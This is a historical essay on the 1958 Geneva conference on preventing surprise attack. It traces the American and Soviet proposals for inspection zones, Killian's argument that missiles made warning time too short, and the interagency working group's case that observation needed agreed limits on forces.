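# The 1958 Geneva Surprise Attack Conference and its failure over inspection zones

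## Before 1958: fear of surprise attack and the first proposals for inspection zones

From 10 November to 18 December 1958, experts from ten countries met in Geneva to study how governments might prevent a surprise attack. Five of the countries belonged to the American-led NATO alliance and five to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The conference ended without an agreed report. The Western experts had come to discuss the technical means of watching aircraft, missiles and troops. The Soviet side wanted to discuss observation together with disarmament, and offered observation mainly within a strip of Europe reaching 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the blocs. Both positions had developed over the previous three years, as the two sides proposed zones that would be open to each other's observers.

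### Why waiting was dangerous

In the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union relied on long-range bombers to deliver their nuclear weapons, and bombers spend most of their time on the ground. By the end of 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs, one of which could wreck an entire airfield. Suppose two countries each keep 1,000 bombers spread across fifty airfields. One sends 200 planes without warning, each carrying one bomb, and half get through. Two bombs reach each airfield, enough to destroy nearly the whole opposing force, and the attacker still has 800 bombers at home. If the other country moves first, the result is reversed. A government in this position has a reason to strike early even if it doesn't want war, because it may lose the ability to retaliate if it waits.

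A state's retaliatory force is the weapons it expects to have left to strike back with after being attacked. If that force is large enough, attacking first is pointless. In the 1950s, though, its size depended on warning time, the interval between the first reliable sign of an attack and its arrival. With a few hours' warning, crews could get many of their bombers into the air. Intercontinental missiles would cut that time to about half an hour, and they could not be recalled after launch.

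In November 1957 the Gaither Panel, a committee advising President Dwight Eisenhower, reported that the American position would be at its strongest for the next two or three years, according to *Summary of Print Volume III*, a U.S. Department of State guide to its published papers. The panel expected the United States and the Soviet Union to be able to annihilate each other within 12 to 20 years, and it wanted urgent study of the danger that either would misjudge whether an attack was under way. American planners were meanwhile working on a procedure, first called "Fail Safe" and then "Positive Control", for launching bombers quickly on an alarm and recalling them if the alarm proved false. The procedure would protect the bombers, but it would also send nuclear-armed aircraft into the air when the other side might be watching its own radar screens.

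In March 1958 the Soviet government protested that an American military jet had crossed into the Soviet Far East. The U.S. Department of State's *FRUS, 1958-60*, a collection of diplomatic papers, records President Eisenhower's reaction. His military advisers had stressed the need to retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be moving towards the United States. He supposed that Soviet leaders might think the same way and take an overflight for the start of a nuclear war.

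Observation seemed to offer a way to reduce the fear of surprise attack. If the United States and the Soviet Union could each see that the other's bombers were standing unloaded, neither would have to act on a guess. But the Soviet Union had much more to lose from being observed than the United States, which was already a fairly open country. Soviet secrecy was a kind of defence, since an attacker cannot bomb an airfield it has not found. Aerial photographs that reassured the other side in peacetime could also help it find targets in a war.

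### Open Skies, 1955

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed fixed control posts where foreign observers would watch ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields for signs that an army was massing.

Eisenhower answered on 21 July, at a summit in Geneva with the Soviet, British and French leaders. Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, addressed the Soviet delegates directly and proposed that the two countries first exchange "a complete blueprint" of their military establishments. Each would then allow aerial inspection, in which the other country flew over its territory to photograph military sites. The visitors could take as many pictures as they liked and carry them home to study. An American paper of 1957, the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum From the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, defined a blueprint more narrowly, as a list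 of fixed installations, forces and major armaments with their locations. The list would include the aircraft and missiles that delivered nuclear weapons but not the weapons themselves.

The plan, soon known as Open Skies, put inspection before disarmament. Eisenhower told the summit that American scientists knew of no method that could ensure nuclear weapons had been eliminated. He argued that governments should therefore test an inspection system first, and reduce their armaments only as far as the system could verify the reductions.

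Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, objected in a letter of 19 September that photographs would not by themselves remove any weapons, and that the plan covered only the two countries' own territory, leaving out American forces and bases on allied soil. To address the second objection, the Americans offered on 7 October to extend the flights to other countries. A few days later Eisenhower (1955), in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, put off a full reply until his doctors let him do more work (he had had a heart attack in September), but said he would accept the Soviet control posts alongside the flights. Bulganin declined again in February 1956. Since the concession on bases did not change his answer, the more important objections were probably the exposure of Soviet territory and the absence of any promise to disarm.

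The UN General Assembly had by then voted 56 to 7 to give priority to both Eisenhower's proposal for inspection flights and Bulganin's for inspection posts. In its resolution, it called both confidence-building measures, meaning agreed steps, such as giving notice or allowing observation, that let rivals see that no attack is being prepared. Eisenhower's proposal, known as Open Skies, became a treaty only in 1992.

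### The first zones

On 17 November 1956 the Soviet government accepted limited aerial photography for the first time. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks* reported from Moscow that the flights could reach up to 500 miles (800 kilometres) on either side of the East–West border in Europe, where the main forces of both alliances stood. This was an inspection zone, a bounded area open to agreed observation from the air, the ground or both. Control posts at airports, ports and railway stations would supplement the flights.

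The offer came with a long list of arms limitations, meaning agreed caps on the number, type, location or readiness of forces, not just observation of them. The four occupying powers would cut their forces in Germany by a third during 1957. All states would close their foreign bases within two years and destroy their nuclear weapons. The geography was also lopsided. An area stretching 800 kilometres west of the border between the two German states includes Paris and London, while one stretching the same distance east ends close to the Soviet frontier.

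Negotiators took up the idea in London in the spring of 1957, in a UN disarmament subcommittee made up of Canada, France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, led the American delegation and Valerian Zorin the Soviet one. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records what Stassen told the council on 23 May about what he thought each side feared. In his view, Soviet leaders worried most about an incident in Europe, perhaps not caused by the United States, that would draw in the Americans and end in the nuclear devastation of the Soviet Union. He said they understood that Americans worried most about a surprise nuclear attack, and were ready to ease that fear if the United States would ease theirs.

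Two zones suited a bargain over inspection, one in Europe and one across Siberia, the Arctic and North America, but the two sides disagreed over the boundaries. On 30 April the Soviet delegation proposed a European zone from the Greenwich meridian to 25° East, and a Pacific zone from 108° East, in Siberia, to 90° West, which runs down the middle of the United States. In *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, Stassen told Zorin that the Pacific zone would open 32 per cent of Soviet territory and 77 per cent of the United States. Much of the Soviet area was thinly developed and lightly garrisoned, he said, while the American area contained nuclear test sites, a major atomic plant and many large air bases. He also said that the European zone would have to move east and north.

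Stassen did find one advance in the Soviet paper, which no longer measured the zone from the border between the two Germanys, a line he had told the Soviet delegation the United States would never accept. He also admitted to the Council that Soviet forces could move out of the zone the United States proposed, which by the Central Intelligence Agency's estimate covered the areas where about 75 per cent of them were then deployed. Any zone has this weakness, and it is more serious for bombers than for tank divisions.

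### The Western package of 29 August 1957

On 2 August John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, presented a joint Western plan for inspection. The four Western members put it into a larger package on 29 August. Lay (1957), in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, later circulated the text to the National Security Council, whose executive secretary he was. The Soviet Union could choose between two areas:

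- all of the continental United States, Alaska, Canada and the Soviet Union; or
- everything north of the Arctic Circle in the Soviet Union, Canada, Alaska, Greenland and Norway, together with the rest of Alaska and Kamchatka, the Aleutian and Kurile Islands, and the American, Canadian and Soviet territory lying north of 50° North between 160° East and 140° West.

If the Soviet government accepted either proposal, the West would also open Europe from 10° West to 60° East, from Ireland to the Urals, and as far south as 40° North. If the Soviet government found that too much, the four Western powers would discuss a smaller European zone, provided it included a significant part of Soviet territory. In every zone, aircraft would take photographs, observers would man ground posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and important airfields, and mobile teams would travel within agreed limits.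 Within three months of the agreement taking effect, governments would hand over inventories of their installations and forces in the zone.

The zone that addressed the American fear therefore came first, and the zone that addressed the Soviet fear was conditional on it. According to the Press's *West's Plan on Arms* (1957), Zorin first reacted by asking why the West wanted to inspect an uninhabited Arctic but had left out its alliances' bases in Africa, Japan and Pakistan. His question about the bases was fair, but his description of the Arctic was unfair, since Stassen wanted to inspect the northern coast partly because of the military installations on the Kola Peninsula, near Norway.

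The rest of the package capped American and Soviet forces at 2.5 million men each, suspended nuclear tests for twelve months and ended the production of nuclear material for weapons, all under inspection. Its last clause made the provisions inseparable, so in 1957 the Western governments were the ones refusing to negotiate observation on its own. Zorin rejected the package without referring it to Moscow, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Apparent Deadlock At London Talks* reported. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, was not surprised. He cabled that the Soviet leaders thought the terms favoured the West so heavily that their refusal was no fair test of whether they wanted an agreement.

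### Stassen's zones

Stassen drew the same conclusion, and in December 1957 he proposed splitting up the package. The report that Lay circulated described two new zones, each of which the United States could offer separately. The European zone would run from about 3° East, just east of Paris, to 28° East, near Minsk, and from 45° North up to the Arctic. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, had already told the alliance that a zone covering at least Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia would improve its security.

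The northern zone would include all of Siberia east of 108° East and the Soviet Arctic as far as Murmansk. In return, the West would open the Arctic parts of Norway, Greenland, Canada and Alaska, and enough of western Canada and the north-western United States to match the Soviet area in square miles. The United States and the Soviet Union would also open equal percentages of their territory. Both zones would have aerial inspection and limited ground inspection.

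The successive boundaries in Europe were these:

| Date | Proposed by | Western edge | Eastern edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1956 | Soviet Union | 800 km west of the East–West border | 800 km east of it |
| Early 1957 | United States, informally | 5° East | 30° East |
| 30 April 1957 | Soviet Union | 0° | 25° East |
| Summer 1957 | Britain and France, within NATO | 5° East | 35° East |
| 29 August 1957 | Four Western powers | 10° West | 60° East |
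| December 1957 | Stassen, within the US government | 3° East | 28° East |

Stassen's zone was as wide as the one the Soviet Union had proposed in April and lay three degrees further east, a little over 200 kilometres at the latitude of Prague. The two sides were now quite close on paper, but Stassen's proposal never left Washington, so the Soviet government had no chance to respond to it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, opposed it. In a second *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, Lay passed on their view that both zones heavily favoured the Soviet Union. The European zone contained most of NATO's installations and troops, but only the satellite states and a sliver of Soviet territory on the other side. The northern zone exposed important American bases and industry in exchange for very little. Stassen had made much the same argument to Zorin in May, that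 equal areas did not have equal military value.

The National Security Council (1958) discussed the matter on 6 January. Dulles agreed with the Chiefs and said that members of Congress from the West Coast were unlikely to let Soviet inspectors into their states while the rest of the country stayed closed. Eisenhower disliked naming a precise area because he expected the Soviet side to accept it and then press for more, and he decided that this was not the time for new proposals. Stassen had argued that a European zone would be an "entering wedge" to loosen the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe, and his report listed the evolution of the Soviet bloc towards more liberal societies among the aims of American disarmament policy. Soviet officials who suspected that inspection was meant to do more than prevent surprise attack were right about Stassen's plans.

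### The Rapacki Plan

Stassen also warned the Council that if the United States did not propose a zone, some other NATO country would. Poland, a Warsaw Pact member, had already done so. On 2 October 1957 its foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, proposed to the UN General Assembly a zone without nuclear weapons made up of Poland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and West Germany. According to the U.S. Department of State's summary, nobody would make, keep or import nuclear weapons or equipment for launching nuclear missiles there, and the nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons against the zone. A control system would check compliance, and a fuller Polish version of February 1958 provided for control from the ground and the air. Inspectors would thus have monitored the four countries' forces and the American, British, French and Soviet units stationed there, but no Soviet or American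 territory.

Unlike Open Skies, which offered inspection first and arms limits later, the Rapacki Plan combined arms limits with inspection. It addressed a fear, which American intelligence considered genuine, of a revived and nationalistic Germany backed by the United States. NATO counted on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet ground forces, but the plan would remove those weapons from West Germany while allowing the Soviet divisions to stay where they were. The State Department attributed Bulganin's endorsement of the idea to a campaign to slow Western military preparations.

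### Bombers over the Arctic, spring 1958

On 18 April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, accused the United States of sending nuclear-armed bombers across the Arctic towards the Soviet Union whenever American radar operators took vague shapes for missiles. He cited United Press reports that he said US Air Force spokesmen had confirmed. The State Department categorically denied the accusation the same day. In private Eisenhower was distressed that the Defense Department had apparently approved the press releases behind the story. On 24 April his staff secretary passed on an order banning American reconnaissance flights over the Soviet Union and other Communist countries.

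The Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council and asked it to call for an end to the flights. Eisenhower replied on 28 April in a letter to Nikita Khrushchev, who had replaced Bulganin as premier a month before. Eisenhower proposed international inspection of the Arctic, with aircraft and ground posts monitoring both sides' territory there. The area was essentially the smaller northern zone from the August package, but he now offered it separately from the other provisions, which had been inseparable in August. Dulles called the proposal a step that governments could take at once, without waiting for a summit.

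The UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958) records that the matter ended on 2 May, when ten members voted for the American resolution and the Soviet Union vetoed it. Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet representative, argued that an inspection zone would not stop the American bomber flights, and that only the United States could remove the danger, by keeping its bombers away from Soviet frontiers. Henry Cabot Lodge, for the United States, replied that inspection would address exactly the concern the Soviet Union had raised. He suspected that the Soviet complaint was meant to keep American bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack".

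Sobolev's objection to the zone's coverage was reasonable, since it left out nearly all of the continental United States, including the home bases of most of the bombers. Lodge's argument about survival was also reasonable, because grounding the alert force would have made a first strike more tempting. But the Soviet Union wanted to limit the bombers' operations, while the United States offered to make them easier to observe. The Council then rejected the Soviet resolution by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining. The resolution had also called for an early summit to discuss surprise attack and other matters, and the British representative objected that this would only postpone action.

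On 19 May Dulles met Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, in Washington. Dulles told him he was pleased that experts might now study how to police a halt to nuclear tests, though the United States would have preferred a study that included broader questions of disarmament.

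## July and August 1958: the call for a conference and the American finding that inspection was not enough

The study of nuclear tests that Dulles discussed with Kuznetsov took place in July and August 1958 at the test-detection conference in Geneva, where experts from the two blocs worked on the technical details of detecting nuclear explosions. Eisenhower answered Khrushchev's letter of 9 May in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, promising to write again shortly about surprise attack and the Arctic zone. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a second conference of experts, this time on the technical questions of surprise attack.

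The United States replied with a note on 31 July, and American officials expected the talks to open in the first week of October. They wanted the experts to concentrate on the "objects of control", the things that inspectors would watch. The experts could refer to inspection zones only as illustrations, a sensible restriction after two years of argument over meridians. The American government defined the subject as the technical aspects of safeguards against surprise attack, although its own scientists had warned three weeks before the note that the subject could not be treated in technical terms alone.

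### Dulles's request

The warning answered a request Dulles had made on 3 July, the day after the Soviet proposal. He had written to James Killian, Eisenhower's special assistant for science and technology and the chairman of the President's Science Advisory Committee. In *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Killian*, Dulles called surprise attack a part of disarmament on which the Soviet Union might negotiate seriously. He admitted that the government had carried out several preliminary studies of inspection zones in the previous three years, but that none had dealt adequately with the specific inspection systems that would work inside a zone, and none had taken missiles into account. The United States had therefore been offering zones in Europe, Siberia and the Arctic without a proper estimate of what inspectors could detect there.

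Dulles asked the committee to work out which Soviet military and industrial activities would give the earliest sign of an attack, and so what inspectors should watch. He wanted answers for the present and for the years when each side would have large numbers of missiles. He also asked the scientists to estimate how much each existing zone proposal would protect the United States, and to suggest other measures that might make an accidental war less likely. He hoped for a preliminary report by 31 July, partly because the government would soon have to discuss the subject with its allies.

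Those discussions had already begun. On 9 July Eisenhower talked about safeguards against surprise attack with John Diefenbaker, the prime minister of Canada, whose territory lay inside every Arctic zone the Americans had proposed. Greene (1958), in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*, recorded that Eisenhower and Dulles met in Ottawa the next day and also discussed the growing foreign pressure to stop nuclear tests.

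### Killian's argument about warning time

Killian replied on 10 July, in *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles*, after some members of his committee had spent two days on the problem. He wrote that surprise attack differed "in kind and in magnitude" from the monitoring of nuclear tests. This mattered because the test-detection conference was the obvious model for a second meeting of experts. No instrument can determine whether a crew fuelling a bomber is going on an exercise or to war. In test detection, scientists can estimate how small an explosion a network of instruments will pick up, then correct the estimate with later measurements. According to the U.S. Department of State, new American tests after the Geneva talks on test detection showed that the proposed network would reliably detect underground explosions only from about 20 kilotons upwards, rather than the 5 the experts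 had believed.

Killian began with the bombers. American radar could give a few hours' warning of approaching aircraft, and inspection flights over Soviet territory or observers in the right places might extend that time greatly. A jet bomber flying at 800 kilometres an hour takes ten hours to cover 8,000 kilometres. Radar in the far north detects it only on the last part of the journey, but an observer beside the runway sees it leave and may have seen the crew loading it the day before. Killian thought the obstacles to such inspection were more military and political than technical. Anyone judging a particular offer would have to estimate what an attacker could hide if inspection covered only a limited zone, or relied on a limited number of observers with limited freedom to travel.

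He also expected the Soviet side to bring up the training flights of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, especially those with nuclear weapons aboard, as Gromyko had done publicly in April. Killian advised the government to study in advance how it could modify the Fail Safe procedure, and what would happen if an agreement limited the number of bombers in the air or restricted their routes. So he was already assuming that the experts would discuss limits on military operations as well as inspection.

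Missiles weakened the case for zones much more. The size of the Soviet satellites showed that the Soviet Union would soon have missiles that could carry a thermonuclear warhead almost any distance, so it could put them anywhere in its territory and still reach the United States. An Arctic zone made some sense against bombers, which had to fly over it or use bases inside it, but it would be useless against a missile launcher in Central Asia. Killian concluded that in the missile era limited zones could not substantially reduce the threat of a surprise attack, "although they may have other attractive features".

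Killian wrote that even unlimited aerial surveillance, whatever scientific devices supported it, could extend warning time only to the length of the missile's flight. That was 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and 15 minutes for an intermediate-range missile, which could cross Europe but not an ocean. A photograph of a missile on its launcher shows that it exists and perhaps that it is ready, but the first unmistakable sign of an attack is the launch itself.

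Fifteen or thirty minutes of warning could still be valuable, since bomber crews waiting beside their aircraft might take off in that time. But a president with thirty minutes to decide whether to retaliate would be in much the position that agreements on surprise attack were supposed to prevent. The science advisers treated warning as a separate subject. According to *Memorandum for Record* (1959), Killian and his colleague Jerome Wiesner reported to Eisenhower the following June on systems for detecting missiles, how the country should respond to a warning, and defences against missiles.

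Killian listed three ways to gain more time: better intelligence indicators, ground surveillance that could track dispersed or mobile launchers, and controls on the design, deployment and numbers of offensive weapons. All three would require observers to look for preparations, such as bombers moving to forward bases or crews positioning and fueling missiles, instead of waiting for the attack.

Observations of such preparations, however, could never show for certain that a government meant to attack, which Killian called an "inherent limitation." At best they showed that its forces had become more ready to fight. A government that fears an attack takes many of the same steps as one planning an attack, so observers could report a defensive alert accurately and still frighten their own side into striking first.

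Killian therefore suggested that a warning system might be dependable only if it were combined with agreed limits on the number or location of weapons. If a government had promised to keep its bombers away from certain bases and inspectors then found them there, that might be a reliable sign of attack. Finding bombers at those bases would be much weaker evidence if the government had made no such promise.

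### A worked example

Killian gave no figures, but invented ones show how his argument works. Suppose that in any month there is one chance in 1,000 that the other side is preparing to attack. If it is, observers will see a raised alert nine times out of ten. Forces also go on alert for exercises and during crises, so observers will see a raised alert in 5 per cent of the months when the other side is not preparing to attack.

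Now suppose the two sides agree to limit the number of bombers at forward bases. An attacker might manage with fewer bombers or hide the extra ones, so observers would see a breach in only eight out of ten cases where an attack is being prepared. A government with no plan to attack has good reason to respect the limit, and would break it, by mistake or for some other purpose, in one month in 1,000. Over 100,000 months, an attack would be in preparation during 100 and 99,900 would be peaceful.

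| | Raised alert | Breach of an agreed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Months with the sign and an attack in preparation | 90 | 80 |
| Months with the sign but no attack in preparation | 4,995 | about 100 |
| Chance of an attack, given the sign | 90 ÷ 5,085 = 1.8% | 80 ÷ 180 = 44% |

When observers see a raised alert, an attack is about 18 times more likely than before, but 98 out of 100 such alerts are still harmless. When they see a breach of the agreement, the chance of an attack is nearly one in two. A breach is the better warning only because the agreement has made the suspicious behaviour rare in peaceful months. The observers are no better at their work, and in this example they miss more of the attacks.

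To get the odds of an attack after a sign appears, multiply the odds beforehand by how often the sign appears when an attack is coming, divided by how often it appears when none is. This ratio is 18 for the alert (90 per cent divided by 5 per cent) and 800 for the breach (80 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent).

The second ratio depends heavily on innocent breaches being rare. If miscounting, or disputes over what the limit covers, produce a breach in one peaceful month in 100, the chance of an attack given a breach falls from 44 per cent to about 7 per cent. A useful limit therefore has to be simple to count and undemanding enough that governments will keep to it when they are nervous. Readiness limits do badly on the second requirement because a government has the most reason to ready its bombers when it fears an attack.

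Killian's argument is also relevant to the old dispute over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Inspectors need a limit to measure behaviour against, and a breach of that limit can serve as a warning only if they can see it.

Killian told Dulles that talks with the Soviet side could not stay on the technical aspects of surveillance for long, and that American planning must assume this. He would carry out the study only with competent people from the State Department, the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and other agencies. He added that the Defense Department could organise it instead if Dulles preferred.

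### Eisenhower's talk with Killian

Killian then made his case to the President. Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, recorded the conversation in *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Eisenhower was inclined to agree that a study of the technical questions alone would mean little, and suggested a small, informal working group that included people from State and Defense. Killian said the problem was mainly to find out whether the other side was preparing for hostilities. He saw some promise in inspection along the northern rim, where it could detect attacks that started in or passed over the area.

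Eisenhower conceded that Open Skies had been designed mainly for attacks by aircraft and might be less effective in the missile era. But he thought aircraft would remain the greatest threat for several years, because neither side would have enough missiles ready. He saw the aim as establishing that bases within some agreed line "have not been brought to a state suggesting imminent attack".

He was right about the pace of the missile programmes. The U.S. Department of State notes that American intelligence tended to overstate Soviet progress, and that the Soviet Union deployed fewer intercontinental missiles than the United States until the late 1960s. An inspection system aimed at bombers would therefore have stayed useful longer than most officials in 1958 expected. But Eisenhower's stated aim had the weakness that Killian had described to Dulles, which was that readiness does not prove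 intent.

On 14 July Eisenhower sent Dulles a memorandum asking for the joint study. The group was to stay small and to use the technical work of Killian's scientists.

### The working group

Seven men signed the resulting report on 15 August. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had helped build the first atomic bombs, chaired the group. Richard Bissell ran the U-2 spy-plane programme at the Central Intelligence Agency, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force had commanded the Strategic Air Command for most of its existence. Philip Farley and Gerard Smith came from the State Department and John Irwin from the Defense Department. The seventh, the physicist Jerrold Zacharias, also led a separate panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, and that panel's technical report became the main appendix.

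The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) stressed that its members had worked as individuals and did not necessarily speak for their agencies, so LeMay's signature did not commit the Air Force. It is still striking that LeMay, with his background, and the man in charge of American spy flights both agreed that watching the other side would not be enough.

The group heard from senior officers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, including General Thomas Power, who then commanded the bombers. It also heard from the chairman of the Watch Committee, the intelligence body that looked for signs of a coming attack. The group calculated that agreed inspections could not begin before late 1960, given the time needed for talks and preparations. An agreement would have to be useful from 1960 to 1963 and beyond, when both sides would have more missiles. This result was uncomfortable for Eisenhower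 because much of the period in which bombers were still the main threat would be over before inspections began.

### Bombers, missiles and local attacks

Zacharias's panel concluded that agreements limited to observation and reporting gave "very inadequate protection" against a massive attack, particularly one with missiles. Observers might find some evidence that bombers were about to attack or that a country was preparing for general war. A small amount of observation would have some value and more would help somewhat, but even unlimited inspection would not be decisive.

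Limits on bomber operations could make the signs of an attack much clearer, as Killian had suggested. But the panel thought that limits on bombers alone would weaken the American air force relative to the Soviet one, and it considered such an agreement highly unlikely. The full group went further and advised that an agreement covering only bombers would put the United States at a disadvantage without reducing the danger of a massive attack, because by the 1960s an attacker would use bombers and missiles together.

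The panel considered three kinds of agreement on missiles. One would slow down the firing of missiles to give the other side more warning, for example by having governments store warheads some distance from the launchers. The panel disliked this idea because such a rule would be extremely complicated for inspectors to monitor and a violator would gain a great deal. A country that secretly kept its warheads on its missiles could fire while its rival was still driving warheads to the launch sites.

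The panel thought a cap on the number of missiles was more promising because it would make an attack less effective. In another invented example, a country has 100 bomber bases, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying its target. An attacker with 300 missiles can send three to each base, and only 12 or 13 bases survive. If the attacker has only 100 missiles, it can send one to each base, and about 50 survive to retaliate.

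Hidden missiles also help an attacker more under a low cap. If the attacker has hidden 50 extra missiles, the defender loses about three more bases under the cap of 300 but 12 or 13 more under the cap of 100. This is probably why the panel insisted that adequate inspection of a missile cap required unrestricted observation from the air and on the ground.

The third possibility was to abolish missiles altogether. The panel thought this might reduce the danger further, provided that inspectors could monitor the ban effectively and the United States kept enough bombers to retaliate.

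The panel discussed local attacks and attacks without nuclear weapons only briefly, but it found observation more useful against them. An army that plans to cross a border has to move troops, fuel and ammunition by road and rail, usually over several days, and people can see it doing so.

The panel also thought that observation could help prevent an accidental war in which one side misread the other's intentions. In the earlier worked example, the chance that an attack is coming falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500 in a month when observers see no raised alert. Observers can therefore provide good reassurance even if they are poor at giving warning, as long as an attacker cannot prepare out of their sight.

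### From warning time to making an attack pointless

Dulles had asked how to get more warning, but these findings led the working group to answer that limits on forces should serve mainly to make a massive surprise attack as unrewarding as possible. Warning time was shrinking, inspection could do less and less to extend it, and signs of an enemy's intentions would grow more ambiguous in the missile age. A missile force that is always close to ready needs little preparation before an attack. If observers see a raised alert in half of all peaceful months and in 95 per cent of the months before an attack, seeing one raises an estimated 0.1 per cent chance of attack to only about 0.2 per cent.

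The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack added that, even with an agreement in place, a country's safety would depend very heavily on how vulnerable its retaliatory force was. The United States could therefore do a good deal about surprise attack on its own by protecting its bombers and missiles. This may have made the report easier for LeMay to sign, since it gave the military a reason to strengthen its forces whatever happened in Geneva. Only extensive disarmament, including the abolition of nuclear weapons, would make a massive nuclear attack impossible, though a lesser agreement could reduce the danger.

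The members listed what the United States might gain from a properly monitored agreement:

- Each side would have more information when it judged the other's actions. If a missile fired by mistake caused a nuclear explosion, for instance, a massive counterattack would be less likely to follow at once.
- The movement of inspectors might partly open the Iron Curtain, the closed border of the Soviet bloc.
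- Lower tension might improve mutual confidence.
- The United States would learn more about the Soviet Union.

The group also listed several dangers alongside these gains. Americans might feel safe because an agreement existed, enforce it carelessly and neglect their defences. Allies might make the same mistake and let NATO weaken. Inspections might miss secret Soviet forces because the procedures were poor or the neutral inspectors incompetent. A technical breakthrough that the drafters had not foreseen might create new threats, and Soviet inspectors in the United States might engage in sabotage or subversion. The group as a whole did not try to weigh the gains against the dangers, so it did not judge whether an agreement would be worth having.

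American officials had usually presented equal access to each other's territory as a fair exchange. In a top-secret paper, however, seven of them acknowledged strong indications that the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union from any balanced arrangement of this kind, because the closed society had more to reveal. Soviet leaders objected to equal access for much the same reason. The acknowledgment makes Soviet demands for something in return easier to understand, though it does not show that the American offers were insincere.

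### What the study left out

The scientific panel had run out of time for several subjects, some of them major. It had not examined the control of nuclear warheads. The full group considered such control questionable, because the United States could not determine the size of the existing Soviet stockpile, but thought the subject could not be neglected. The panel also had not covered naval forces, even though submarines would eventually carry missiles. Kistiakowsky raised that omission again after the conference, when he told Eisenhower of his doubts about inspection.

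Allies, China and the Soviet satellite states were also missing. The panel had not studied local limits on conventional forces in unstable regions such as the Middle East, where American marines had landed in Lebanon a month before. It wanted more work on this, but as a much lower priority for October.

The panel's comparisons are also less reliable because it considered only selected agreements that appeared relatively easy to monitor, and sketched the inspection arrangements only in outline. The group therefore asked for a search for other types of agreement that might suit the United States better. It also pointed out that "free access" could never be complete, because both countries would want to exclude some places, with code rooms as the extreme example, and weapons could be hidden in any excluded place.

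### Advice for the October meeting

The working group doubted that the talks could address surprise attack effectively unless they went beyond inspection. More effective safeguards appeared to require limits on the readiness and location of forces, or on their size and type. Soviet proposals already emphasised such limits, including restrictions on bomber flights, the closing of American bases overseas and the Rapacki Plan.

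The two sides agreed only in part. The Americans had concluded that some arms limits were necessary, but they wanted limits that reduced the advantage of striking first and that inspectors could check. Closing overseas bases might meet neither requirement, and if it crowded American bombers onto fewer airfields, it would make them easier to destroy.

The group suggested telling the Soviet government in advance what the American experts would be willing to discuss. The American ambassador in Moscow had handed over an informal agenda before the test-detection conference, and the group thought this might have helped make those talks fruitful. For the October meeting, it proposed that the experts discuss only measures that inspectors could and would monitor. This rule would have allowed them to consider a cap on missiles or a limit on bomber readiness. The meeting's official definition stressed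 technical safeguards and left it unclear whether they could discuss such limits.

The members thought even a general discussion of how a surprise attack might happen could be useful, because it would show how Soviet experts saw the military situation. They insisted that the experts should not negotiate, particularly if the discussion turned to limits on forces, and that the delegation would need careful rules on disclosing classified information.

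The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack agreed with Killian that inspection zones had "very limited value" for warning of a massive attack. It thought they might have some value in guarding against local attacks, testing inspection methods and building confidence, provided that nobody overestimated the safety a zone gave them. A trial in a strip of central Europe could still show whether inspectors were able to count aircraft and report home reliably, and whether the host governments let them work.

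The government would have to decide which limits it could accept before the experts could discuss any sensibly, and a long fight over the delegation's instructions followed that autumn. Kistiakowsky, in *Letter From Kistiakowsky to Killian*, made clear that his group was not recommending any American position for the talks. He added that the group was convinced that preparing for them would be very complex and that the government had very little time. The talks were due to open about seven weeks later.

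## September to November 1958: what each delegation was prepared to discuss

By mid-September the talks had slipped from October to November, and Washington officials were still arguing over the delegation's terms of reference. Killian's aide W. H. Minshull explained the dispute in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (1958), ahead of Killian's meeting on 25 September with Dulles and Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense. The three men had to decide whether the American experts could discuss only inspection or also limits on the readiness, location and size of forces. Kistiakowsky's group had concluded in August that the threat could not be greatly reduced without such limits.

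The State Department had drafted the instructions after quietly consulting Killian's office, and limited the proposed agenda. On 19 September officials from State, Defense, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and Killian's office reviewed the draft and agreed on all but three agenda items. Lieutenant General Clovis Byers, for the Defense Department, wanted those three deleted. The State Department's representatives were just as determined to keep them because they thought the discussion would be unproductive without them.

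### The Chiefs' case for inspection only

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had formally taken the position that the experts must discuss only inspection. They argued that limits on forces were disarmament, which was not the subject of the meeting. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, forwarded this view to the State Department on 30 August but did not endorse it as the Defense Department's own. As far as Minshull knew, the Chiefs had never formally defended their position, but he kept hearing the same arguments from officers in private.

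The officers began with the balance of forces. The United States relied on great strength in a few types of weapons to deter a Soviet military that was more varied and larger overall. An agreement to limit bombers and intercontinental missiles would reduce the main American strength and leave most of the Soviet strength alone. They also thought even discussing such limits was unsafe, because Soviet propaganda and public opinion would pull the government towards an agreement. Congress would then feel safe and cut the military budget.

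The argument about the balance of forces applies only to some agreements. Kistiakowsky's group had also warned against limiting bombers alone, but its scientists saw promise in a cap on missiles, where the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead.

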